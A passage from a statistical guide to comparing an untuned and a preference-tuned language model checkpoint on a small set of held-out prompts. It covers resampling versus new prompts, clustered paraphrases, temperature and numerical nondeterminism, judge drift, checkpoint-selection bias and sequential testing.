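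Adding prompts doesn't remove the bias that arises when the judge's error rate differs between the two models. Suppose both models fail 30% of vague requests, but the tuned model's failures are longer and more polite, and the judge wrongly passes 20% of them, compared with 10% of the untuned model's failures. The tuned model will score 3 points higher on average even though its true failure rate is the same, and with enough prompts that difference will be statistically significant.

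## More prompts or more answers per prompt

The sample-size formulas assume that the prompts are unrelated and that each model answers every prompt once. A team that has run out of prompts can still collect more results by resampling, which means drawing several answers from the same model to the same prompt, or by writing variants of existing prompts. These results provide less information than results on new prompts, sometimes slightly less and sometimes far less.

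### Variation between prompts and between answers

A model that samples its answers has some probability of passing each prompt, and one answer shows only whether it passed that time. If both checkpoints pass a prompt half the time, they will disagree on it in half of all runs, even if tuning changed nothing. Some of the five discordant pairs in the running example may be due to sampling alone.

Miller separates this noise from real differences between prompts:

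$$\text{Var}(\text{delta}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_t^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true change in pass rate varies from prompt to prompt. The terms $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ measure how much the scores of the untuned and tuned models vary between answers to the same prompt. More prompts reduce the whole expression, but more answers reduce only the part divided by $K$.

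Miller's example has 198 prompts, with $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and $\sigma_u^2 = \sigma_t^2 = 1/6$. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in percentage points for two ways of dividing the same number of answers among prompts.

| Answers from each model | Same 198 prompts, several answers each | New prompts, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 396 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 792 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
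| 1,980 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 6.6 | 0 |

Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points for one and ten answers per prompt, which are the same results rounded down. Ten answers per prompt nearly halve the minimum detectable effect, but no number of answers brings it below 6.6 points. Using four times as many prompts, with one answer each, would also bring it to 6.6 points. With the corrected variance of 1/12 instead of 1/9, the minimum detectable effect is 6.8 points with ten answers per prompt, 5.7 with unlimited answers, and 4.1 with ten times as many prompts and one answer each.

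If each model gives $N$ answers in total, the variance is $(K\omega^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_t^2)/N$, which is lowest at $K = 1$. So if new prompts cost nothing, it is always best to collect one answer per prompt.

### How much of the noise comes from the answers

Miller's variances are invented, and with real ones resampling can help much more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from answers and from the choice of questions for a very large number of model pairs, mostly on maths and coding tests. The noise from answers was usually larger at ordinary sampling temperatures. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, a paired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 8 points for significance. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

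The effect was strongest for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, which is close to what happens in preference tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. At that ratio, ten answers per prompt would cut the standard error of the delta to 35% of its original size, and ten times as many prompts would cut it to 32%. When Wang also averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference between the runs rose from 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09) to 3.5 (p = 0.0005).

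Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, seems to find the opposite, but for average accuracy rather than a paired delta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added questions first. The difficulty of the sampled questions affects average accuracy but largely cancels in a paired delta, so Wang's results are the better guide for comparing two checkpoints. They cover only tests with correct answers, though, and may not carry over to a judge's verdicts on open-ended requests.

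Resampling can also make a result look more general than it is. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models 80 times on small sets of competition maths problems. They propose an interval for a model's score that narrows towards zero as runs are added, which is correct for those problems but ignores the uncertainty from choosing them. With 30 problems of evenly spread difficulty and 80 answers to each, the standard error from the answers is about 0.8 points, but drawing a different 30 problems would add a standard error of 5.3 points. Ignoring the choice of problems is appropriate only when no other problems matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions.

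A team can estimate the split from a pilot with several answers per prompt. Suppose it draws five answers from each checkpoint to each of its 20 vague requests. It calculates the average score per prompt, subtracts one checkpoint's average from the other's, and finds that the differences have a variance of 0.065. Within a prompt, each model's scores have an average variance of 0.10 (calculated with $K-1$ in the denominator). The 0.065 still contains some answer noise, because an average of five answers is itself uncertain. Removing it gives

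$$\omega^2 \approx 0.065 - \frac{0.10 + 0.10}{5} = 0.025$$

Without this correction, the team would conclude that more answers can't help. Wang found that omitting it for a set of maths problems, with five answers each, made the estimate of this variance wrong by about 70%, and using more problems did not fix the error.

For these 20 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is about 30 points with one answer per model, 16 with five, and 10 with an unlimited number. With 100 prompts and one answer per model, it would be 13 points. These figures use the normal approximation, which is optimistic for so few prompts. The estimate of $\omega^2$ is also rough because it comes from only 20 prompts.

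### When to resample

Resampling makes sense when prompts are expensive or when answers to the same prompt vary widely. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one more pair of answers costs $c_a$ to generate and score, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a} \times \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_t^2}{\omega^2}}$$

If a prompt takes as much work as 20 pairs of answers, the best number of answers per prompt is about 13 with the pilot's variances and 8 with Miller's. If the prompts come from a log of real requests and need no work, the formula gives a number near zero, so one answer per prompt is best.

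The team can estimate how much the answers vary by repeating only some of the prompts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat selected tasks and use the disagreements between runs to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, they allowed 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of the 16, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method helps most when the repeated runs agree.

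The judge sometimes adds more noise than either the prompts or the answers. Messing analysed safety ratings of 141 model responses and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every verdict eight times improved on this by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A judge's general strictness mostly cancels in a delta, but its disagreements with other judges about particular answers do not, so adding a second judge may be more useful than sampling a sixth answer per prompt.

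### Why pooled answers can't go into McNemar's test

McNemar's test assumes that discordant pairs are independent. The team's 200 pairs of results break this assumption because each model answered every prompt ten times, and pairs from the same prompt are related. Suppose the answers in the running example were perfectly repeatable, so that each of the ten runs gained the same 4 prompts and lost the same 1. The pooled table would show 40 gained and 10 lost, and the exact p-value would fall from 0.375 to 0.00002, although the extra runs added no information.

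Real answers vary, so the error is usually smaller. With the pilot's variances and ten answers per prompt, the pooled test would give a false positive about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The pooled result also depends on how the team pairs the two models' answers, which is arbitrary because the third answer from one model has no special connection to the third answer from the other. If both models pass a prompt five times out of ten, different pairings could give as few as zero or as many as ten discordant pairs.

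The solution is to average each model's scores on each prompt, subtract one model's average from the other's, and test the 20 differences. McNemar's test doesn't apply because the scores are no longer passes and fails, but the sign-flip test on the mean does. Averaging still narrows the interval. If the mean difference remained at 15 points with ten answers per prompt, the pilot's variances would give an interval of about +6 to +24 points, compared with −6 to +36 from single answers.

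A model's average score rises when it gives correct answers more consistently. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. Their averages differ by 30 points, but if each model answered repeatedly and submitted its most common answer, both would be right every time. For the vague requests, the average is the right measure because each user sees only one answer.

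A similar problem arises whenever one source supplies many results. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tuned a text-similarity model to place statements closer together when the same person would endorse both. They tested it on 11 datasets from online debates. Each test item was a triplet of something a participant wrote, a statement that participant liked, and one they liked less. A single participant could supply hundreds of triplets. McNemar's test on the triplets was significant for 10 of the 11 datasets, but a Wilcoxon test on the model's accuracy per participant was significant for only 5.

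Blair and colleagues attribute the difference on four of the datasets to low power, because these had only 4, 4, 5 and 6 participants. They are right that the Wilcoxon test was unlikely to give a significant result with so few. It needs at least six non-zero differences to do so, which three of the four datasets could not provide.

The other explanation is that McNemar's test overstates the evidence, because triplets from one person share that person's opinions and writing. On the Bowling Green dataset, which had 67 participants in the test, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.03 and McNemar's was about $10^{-189}$. Even if all 67 participants had improved, the Wilcoxon p-value could not have been lower than about $10^{-20}$. McNemar's test, unlike the Wilcoxon test, also gives more weight to participants with more triplets. On a dataset about universal basic income, average accuracy per participant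 rose by 3 points, but the paper's main results, which weight triplets equally, show a fall from 69.2% to 61.9%. The significant McNemar result for that dataset may therefore reflect a fall in accuracy.

Both explanations are probably correct. The Wilcoxon test was too weak on the small datasets, and McNemar's test can't make up for having so few participants. The small datasets are inconclusive about new participants. The pooled result is much stronger, with a gain of 2.0 points across 442 participants and a Wilcoxon p-value of $3.4 \times 10^{-9}$.

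### Paraphrases and template variants

Paraphrases of one request, or copies of one template with different names and numbers, form a cluster. The model tends to pass or fail them together, so each one adds less information than an unrelated prompt. With $m$ prompts per cluster, the variance of the average is larger than for unrelated prompts by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

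The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If the results for prompts in the same cluster are no more alike than those for prompts in different clusters, $\rho$ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If all prompts in a cluster always give the same result, $\rho$ is 1 and the whole cluster counts as one prompt.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Qiu tested one small maths model on repeated draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each draw used 100 templates with one problem from each, and 9.2 points when it used 10 templates with ten problems from each. The value of $\rho$ was about 0.74.

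The formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} \approx 2.8$, but the measured factor was 3.5. The 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, so they resembled each other more than draws from an unlimited supply would. For a team whose prompts represent an unlimited population, 2.8 is the right factor.

The ordinary confidence interval was about 13.5 points wide in both designs, but its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10, so its width doesn't show the problem.

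If the team writes five variants of each of its 20 vague requests, it will have 100 prompts. With $\rho = 0.74$, the design effect is 3.96, so these count as about 25 unrelated prompts. At a discordance rate of 25%, the minimum detectable effect falls from 31 points to 28, whereas 100 unrelated prompts would lower it to 14. Even an unlimited number of variants per request would count as only $20/0.74 \approx 27$ unrelated prompts.

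Other kinds of cluster are much less uniform:

| Prompts that share a source | $\rho$ | Value of 20 clusters of five, in unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks from one code repository | 0.04 | 86 |
| One maths question in several languages | 0.28 | 47 |
| Maths problems from one template | 0.74 | 25 |

The first and last values come from Qiu. The value for translations follows from Miller's finding that accounting for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a set of 250 questions, each in ten languages.

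All three describe the score of a single model, and $\rho$ for the difference between two checkpoints may be lower. A template that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so the effect cancels in the difference. But if tuning fixes some templates completely and leaves others unchanged, $\rho$ could be high. Qiu also averaged 16 answers per problem, which removes most of the answer noise. With one answer per prompt, that noise makes prompts in a cluster look less alike and lowers $\rho$.

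The team should therefore estimate $\rho$ from its own per-prompt differences. If $B$ is $m$ times the variance of the cluster averages, and $W$ is the average variance within clusters, the estimate is

$$\rho \approx \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

Estimating $\rho$ accurately takes a fair number of clusters. When Qiu estimated it from problems based on only six original questions, the predicted growth in the standard deviation was up to 38% too low. With 15 or more questions, the error was usually within 16%.

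For the final test, the team can avoid estimating $\rho$ by averaging the differences within each cluster and applying the sign-flip test to the 20 averages. Miller's clustered standard errors also avoid this estimate, but they and similar methods are risky with few clusters. When Qiu calculated the interval by resampling whole templates, coverage with 10 templates was still only 85%.

Five answers to one wording average out only the randomness in the answers, while five paraphrases with one answer each also average out the effect of wording. In Messing's MMLU experiment, rewording the instructions continued to reduce the error once the questions ran out. If the team can't find new requests, it should paraphrase the ones it has, as long as each paraphrase leaves out the same detail.

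### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its answers. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next token, so it should give the same answer every time. This seems to remove the answer noise without the need to sample more answers per prompt.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature can move noise into the variance between questions, which resampling can't reduce. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and sampling the answers adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is the same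 as for a single sampled answer at normal temperature, but averaging several answers can no longer reduce it.

Wang measured noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from randomness in the answers at 0.8.

Temperature zero also changes what the team measures. Suppose the model's first token determines whether it asks for the missing detail, and tuning raises the chance of asking from 20% to 45% on every prompt. At temperature zero neither checkpoint asks, so the delta is zero. If tuning raised the chance from 45% to 55%, the delta would be 100 points. Users who receive sampled answers would see gains of 25 and 10 points in the two cases.

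Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that limited numerical precision can make results differ between runs. A tiny rounding difference can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Messing cites standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero.

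If the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score, which removes the answer noise without changing the temperature. A request for clarification takes more than one token, so this method doesn't apply. The team should instead test both checkpoints at the temperature its users will get, and average several answers per prompt if the results are too noisy.

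## Enlarging the prompt set from stored checkpoints

A team with 20 held-out prompts can enlarge the set months after training if it has kept both the untuned and the tuned checkpoint. It can collect new prompts, generate answers from both models and score them without repeating the training. Both models must behave as they did in the first test, which depends on more than their weights.

### What to store

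Preference tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights of a larger model. An adapter works properly only with the exact model it started from, and developers sometimes replace a published model's files without changing its name. The team should therefore record that model's revision identifier or, better, keep a copy, which takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. If supervised fine-tuning came before preference tuning, the team needs to copy the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one.

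| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Both checkpoints, or the adapter and the exact revision of its base model | The adapter changes the wrong weights |
| Tokenizer (splits text into the units a model reads) and chat template (marks where each turn begins) | The model sees requests in a format it never trained on |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) | An instruction to ask questions can appear or disappear |
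| Decoding settings, including temperature and length limit | A short limit cuts answers off before the question |
| Software versions and numerical precision | Nobody can explain why old answers no longer come out the same |
| The judge's exact version and instructions | The pass mark moves |
| All training prompts | The team can't find duplicates among the new prompts |
| Held-out prompts, with every answer and verdict | There is nothing to check a rerun against |

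Software can do most of this record-keeping. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training system that writes a manifest for every model it releases, listing the parent model, the datasets, the training settings and the results of all release checks. The system refuses to overwrite an existing release. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, saves each version's outputs and stores the test set with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

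### From new prompts to a test result

1. Write down the number of new prompts, the test, the significance level and the rule for missing answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, an attempt lost to a technical failure counts as unsolved for the model that made it.
2. Draw the new prompts at random from the source of the old ones. If the original pool has prompts left over, they are the best choice. Paraphrases of the old requests would add much less information.
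3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates of training prompts before generating any answers.
4. Generate answers from both checkpoints in one session, under identical settings. Alternating between the models means that a change on the server affects both.
5. Run the old prompts through both models again.
6. Remove the model names, shuffle the answers and give all of them to one judge.
7. Run the planned test once.

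The fifth step should reproduce the old totals approximately, but not every verdict. Yang and Wang sent some of their engineering problems to the same models twice. Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks the first time and 8 the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same. Verdicts on the easier cases hardly changed. Neither Opus 5 nor Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rejected any of the 38 valid designs in either run.

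With 20 prompts, this check only catches large errors, because an exact McNemar test between the two runs of one checkpoint can't detect a shift smaller than 30 points. A wrong chat template might cause a shift that large, but a slightly different system prompt probably wouldn't. For a more sensitive check, the team can compute the log-probability each checkpoint assigns to its own stored answers. Rounding changes these values very little, while a wrong template or base model usually changes them a lot.

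### What 234 prompts cost

Detecting a true gain of 10 points at a discordance rate of 30% takes 234 prompts. With one answer per prompt from each model, that means 468 answers and 468 verdicts. The rerun adds 40 answers. The judge should score those and rescore the 40 stored ones, which brings the total to 508 answers and 548 verdicts.

The amount of work depends mostly on how much people do by hand. If a new prompt takes five minutes to write and check, the prompts take 19.5 hours. If a person scores an answer in one minute, scoring takes about 9 hours. At ten seconds per answer, generation takes less than an hour and a half, even if the models answer one prompt at a time. With prompts from a log and a language model as judge, the whole evaluation might fit into an afternoon. Planning for a gain of 5 points instead would raise the requirement to 940 prompts and 1,880 answers.

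### Duplicates of training prompts

A tuned model may do better on training prompts and their near-copies without improving much elsewhere. Suppose tuning adds 30 points on near-copies and 5 points on unrelated requests. If a fifth of the new prompts are near-copies, the measured delta will average 10 points, twice the gain on unrelated requests. Adding more prompts with the same share of near-copies will narrow the interval around the delta but won't remove this bias.

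Exact duplicates are easy to find after removing differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. "Book me a table" and "Can you get us a table somewhere?" make the same request but share only the words "a table", so the team also needs a measure of similarity in meaning, such as the distance between text embeddings. No similarity threshold works for every dataset, so a practical method is to list the most similar training prompt next to each new prompt, sort by similarity, and have a person read down the list until the matches are no longer close.

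Prompts can also be related because they come from the same source. Ai and colleagues trained a model with DPO on their comparisons of advertisement placement. Each conversation appears in many comparisons, so they put each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the comparisons at random, the model would have seen nearly all of the test conversations during training.

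Strict filtering has a drawback too, because it makes the set less typical of actual use if many real users send requests that resemble the training prompts. The team has to set the filtering rule before it sees any answers and apply it to the old 20 prompts too. A cautious alternative is to keep the near-copies as a separate group and report their delta alongside the main one.

New prompts can also differ from the old ones because they were collected later. Users may ask about different things in an autumn log than in a spring log. Comparing the untuned model's pass rate on the two sets is a rough check, but on 20 prompts that rate has a standard error of 11 points, so only a very large difference would be detectable. Reading a sample from each set is probably more useful. If the new prompts are of a different kind, their delta measures transfer to that kind, and averaging it with the old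 delta describes neither population.

### Identical settings for both models

Sometimes the untuned model has already answered the new prompts in an earlier project. Reusing those answers would halve the generation work, but any difference in settings would become part of the delta. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. The models averaged 53.5% with thinking mode on and 15.8% with it off. Comparing old answers from one mode with new answers from the other would therefore show an effect of about 38 points, even without any training.

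Even if the team tests a model with the same settings before and after training, the change in score can depend on which settings it chooses. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to imitate copies of themselves with thinking mode switched off. This lowered the average score by 16.9 points when they tested both versions with thinking on, but by only 1.8 points with it off. They used self-distillation, not preference tuning, but any training that changes how a model reasons could have the same effect. The team should therefore test in the mode its users will get.

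Matching the settings doesn't make the answers repeat word for word either, because rounding varies with the order in which computers add numbers. That order depends on the number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less likely in another (46.64% to 46.65%).

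In one experiment, four models ran at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. Two ordinary chat models had standard deviations of just under 2 points on AIME'24 and less than 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. Calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation. Reasoning models vary more because they write thousands of words, so an early change can affect more of the text that follows.

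On a rented endpoint the team can't control these conditions. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), hosted models look random at temperature zero largely because servers combine requests from different users, and driver and library updates can also change results. Specially written code can make outputs identical to the last bit, but the team doesn't need it if it samples answers at ordinary temperature, because rounding then adds little to the existing randomness, which favours neither model. A difference in precision between the two checkpoints is more serious. If one runs in 16-bit and the other is compressed to 4-bit, the compression may lower only the second model's score.

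### A changed judge

If the judge becomes more lenient between two evaluations, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Suppose both models truly pass 55% of requests, and a new version of the judge passes a tenth of the answers that the old version would have failed. If the old version scored the untuned model and the new version scores the tuned one, the tuned model will appear 4.5 points better when the two are equally good. With 234 prompts and a discordance rate of 30%, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 24%.

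Average scores may not reveal such a change. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) examined revisions to software that tests video models on 506 pairs of possible and impossible scenes. One revision, which repaired a fault, changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, and another changed 415, or about a fifth. A check that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted both. A language-model judge can drift more on open-ended requests, which lack the fixed correct answers of the video tests.

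The remedy is easy if the team has kept the models' answers, because it can send all of them to the current judge in one shuffled batch. The team can also compare the judge's old and new verdicts on the 40 stored answers to see whether a changed result comes from the judge or from the models. For a comparison the team expects to repeat, a judge with downloadable weights is safer than one hosted by a company that may withdraw it.

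### Prompts that helped choose the checkpoint

A training run usually leaves several checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. Li and colleagues scored two of their models every 50 steps up to step 300 and found that accuracy generally declined as training continued. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is reasonable, but that score is then biased upwards.

Suppose a training run saves six checkpoints, none of them truly better than the untuned model, and the team keeps whichever does best on the 20 held-out prompts. At a discordance rate of 30%, each delta has a standard error of about 12 points. If the six deltas correlate at 0.5, the best one will average about +11 points. Choosing on 234 prompts would reduce this false gain to about 3 points.

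Prompts used to choose a checkpoint are development data, even though the model never trained on them. If the team has stored its checkpoints, it can correct the mistake later by freezing the chosen one and testing it on new prompts. The new prompts also become development data once someone uses them to choose the next model. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a rule for accepting model updates, points to reusable-holdout methods for test sets that must serve many evaluations. Using new prompts is simpler for a team that can write 234 more requests.

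### Adding prompts until the result is significant

The tempting shortcut is to add a batch of prompts, test, and add another batch if the result isn't significant yet. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chances accumulate. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated by how much for tests at equally spaced points in a growing dataset:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 | Level each test needs for 5% overall |
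|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly than it would for separate datasets, because each test includes the data from the previous ones. It still approaches 100%, so a team that keeps adding prompts and retesting indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually. Pocock's figures are for normally distributed outcomes. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found similar inflation with pass/fail outcomes, with false positive rates above 8% for two tests and above 11% for four. The exact McNemar test has a lower false positive rate on small sets, but repeated testing raises that rate too.

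Stopping because a result looks hopeless produces fewer false positives than planned, but it also makes the team miss more real gains.

Fixing the number of prompts in advance avoids the problem. The team can look at the results as they arrive, as long as it continues to the planned number and counts only the final test. This is inefficient when the gain is very large, because the gain would have been obvious much earlier.

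### Planned looks

Group-sequential designs allow a few tests during data collection but set a stricter threshold for each. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, as in the last column of the table. He illustrates it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the fifth analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, with a p-value of 0.04. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but with five analyses the threshold is 0.0158, so Pocock considers the difference interesting but inconclusive.

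O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that are extremely strict at first and relax towards the end. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives formulas for both versions, which lead to these p-value thresholds for five looks:

| Share of prompts scored | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0158 | 0.008 |
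| 80% | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

If the team looks at results early, it must be ready to score more prompts in total. To keep 80% power with five looks, the maximum rises from 234 prompts to about 288 with Pocock's thresholds, or 241 with O'Brien and Fleming's. The second design adds few prompts, but its first look is useless here. A fifth of the set contains about 14 discordant pairs, and even if all of them were gains, the exact p-value would be 0.0001, which is too high to stop the test at that look.

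In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's approach to a leaderboard of 206 models that read both images and text. Their program scores 600 examples, then adds 100 at a time. Stopping once the interval around a model's score had narrowed to ±2.5 points cut evaluation by 80%. That saving comes from a very large benchmark, and the first 600 examples alone are more than twice what this team needs in total. The method also assumes independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a fixed number of looks. If the team can't say in advance when it will look, it can use a spending function, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes as a way to divide the 5% over a flexible schedule.

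### Tests that allow a look at any time

An always-valid test keeps its false positive rate however often the team looks and whenever it stops. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each discordant pair, bets a fixed share $\lambda$ of its current wealth that the tuned model has gained the prompt. After $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the wealth is

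$$W = (1+\lambda)^b\,(1-\lambda)^c$$

If tuning makes no difference, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40. Running a second series of bets on losses gives a two-sided test with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

With $\lambda = 1/3$, which is the best choice if gains outnumber losses two to one, the 4 gains and 1 loss of the running example bring the wealth to 2.1. With no losses, it would take 13 gains to reach 40, compared with 6 for the exact McNemar test, because this test lets a team stop at any point. If tuning gains 20% of prompts and loses 10%, a team that gives up after 234 prompts has about 65% power, compared with 80% for the fixed test. However, the team can instead keep adding prompts, which is not allowed with the fixed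 test.

Each bet needs an independent result, and shuffling related items doesn't make them independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) therefore uses a whole block of related items for each bet. This means one bet per cluster of paraphrases, and one bet per prompt when a prompt has several answers.

Two recent methods use always-valid tests to decide whether a model update is an improvement. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, asks for human labels only where the two models' predictions differ. If such disagreements are rare enough, the update can't have done much harm and needs no labels. In replays of updates that needed labels, the method used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random. The experiments included fine-tuned language models, but only on classification tasks. Balachandran excludes judged and preference-based scores from the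 guarantees. Two answers to a vague request nearly always differ in wording even if both deserve a pass, so the method would save the team no labelling.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) covers free text. A language-model judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label one prompt at a time, and the labels correct the judge's errors until the evidence shows that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. Labelling mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure forces the test to keep all its bets small, because a rarely chosen prompt gets a large weight when it is chosen, and one surprise could then wipe out the wealth the test has accumulated as evidence. On updates of models answering MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, labelling by uncertainty took 9.5 times as many labels as the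 paper's design, and random labelling without the judge took 5.4 times as many.

The number of labels needed still depends on how close the decision is and how accurate the judge is. In simulations with 3,000 free-text prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, recognising a true gain of 7 points took 1,535 labels with a judge that was right 84% of the time, and 518 with an almost perfect judge. The guarantee covers the accuracy change on those 3,000 prompts, not on the population they came from. Zhou and colleagues mention samples from a larger population only as an extension. With a pool of 234 prompts, the method could save labels, but the team would still have to allow for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

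Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for the score of a single model. In nine trials with 200 items and ten answers to each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers and changed scores by at most 2.2 points. In the trial with the largest saving, it stopped after 54 answers, which cover at most 54 of the 200 items, so the items have to come in random order. For a delta, an interval of ±5 points at a discordance rate of 30% takes about 450 prompts. The interval's width depends mainly on how many pairs are discordant and hardly on which model they favour, so this rule doesn't favour stopping when the delta happens to be large by chance.

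With 234 prompts, it is probably best to fix the number in advance. Scoring takes a day or two at most, so stopping early saves little time, and readers can check the result with an ordinary McNemar test. Sequential methods are more useful when specialists have to score each answer or when the team may need thousands of prompts.

### Pooling the old prompts or confirming with the new ones

The team now has 20 old prompts with a known result and has to decide whether they count towards the 234. Counting them would mean 20 fewer new prompts, but the team probably wouldn't have continued if the first result had been bad, so including them would bias the new test towards a good result.

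Suppose tuning made no difference and the discordance rate is 30%. A chi-square test on 234 new prompts would show a significant gain 2.5% of the time. If the team instead adds 214 new prompts to the 20 old ones, of which 4 were gained and 1 was lost, this chance rises to 4.8%. It would be 12% if 7 of the old prompts had been gained and none lost. Reusing the old prompts also shifts the estimated gain. If the true gain is 10 points, including the old set, which showed a 15-point gain, raises the expected estimate to only 10.4 points, but an old set with a 35-point gain would raise it to 12.1.

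Leaving out the old prompts reduces power only slightly. For a true gain of 10 points, a test on the 214 new prompts alone has 77% power, and adding 20 more restores the planned 80%. The test on new prompts is then an independent confirmatory test that needs no correction for the earlier one, and it remains valid even if the team used the old prompts to choose the checkpoint.

*TestPrism* (2026) reports a confirmation of this kind, although for a change of strategy rather than of weights. Its developers froze one new strategy, fixed the direction of the test in advance, and compared the strategy with the original on 100 separate tasks, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for both. The new strategy gained 12 tasks and lost 2, raising the success rate from 48% to 58% (exact p = 0.0065 one-sided, 0.013 two-sided). A hundred tasks were enough because only 14% of the results changed, and at that discordance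 rate, detecting a true gain of 10 points takes about 108 prompts.

Pooling the old and new prompts is the better choice if the team committed in writing, before seeing the first result, to enlarging the set whatever that result was. The old prompts must come from the same source as the new ones and have had no part in choosing the checkpoint, and the same judge must score everything. The benefit of pooling grows with the size of the old set, because leaving out 150 of 234 prompts would discard most of the data. A team that expects to enlarge a set of that size should plan the first test as one look of a group-sequential design. With only 20 old prompts, it is simpler to report their result separately and keep using them to check reruns.

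## Claims about the generalisation gap and the training method

The generalisation gap is the delta on the training prompts minus the delta on the held-out prompts. A large gap suggests that the model learned many training prompts separately instead of learning a general way of answering.

Suppose the tuned model in the running example had lost one more held-out prompt, and the team also tests both checkpoints on 200 training prompts:

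| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 200 | 20 |
| Gained / lost | 56 / 16 | 4 / 2 |
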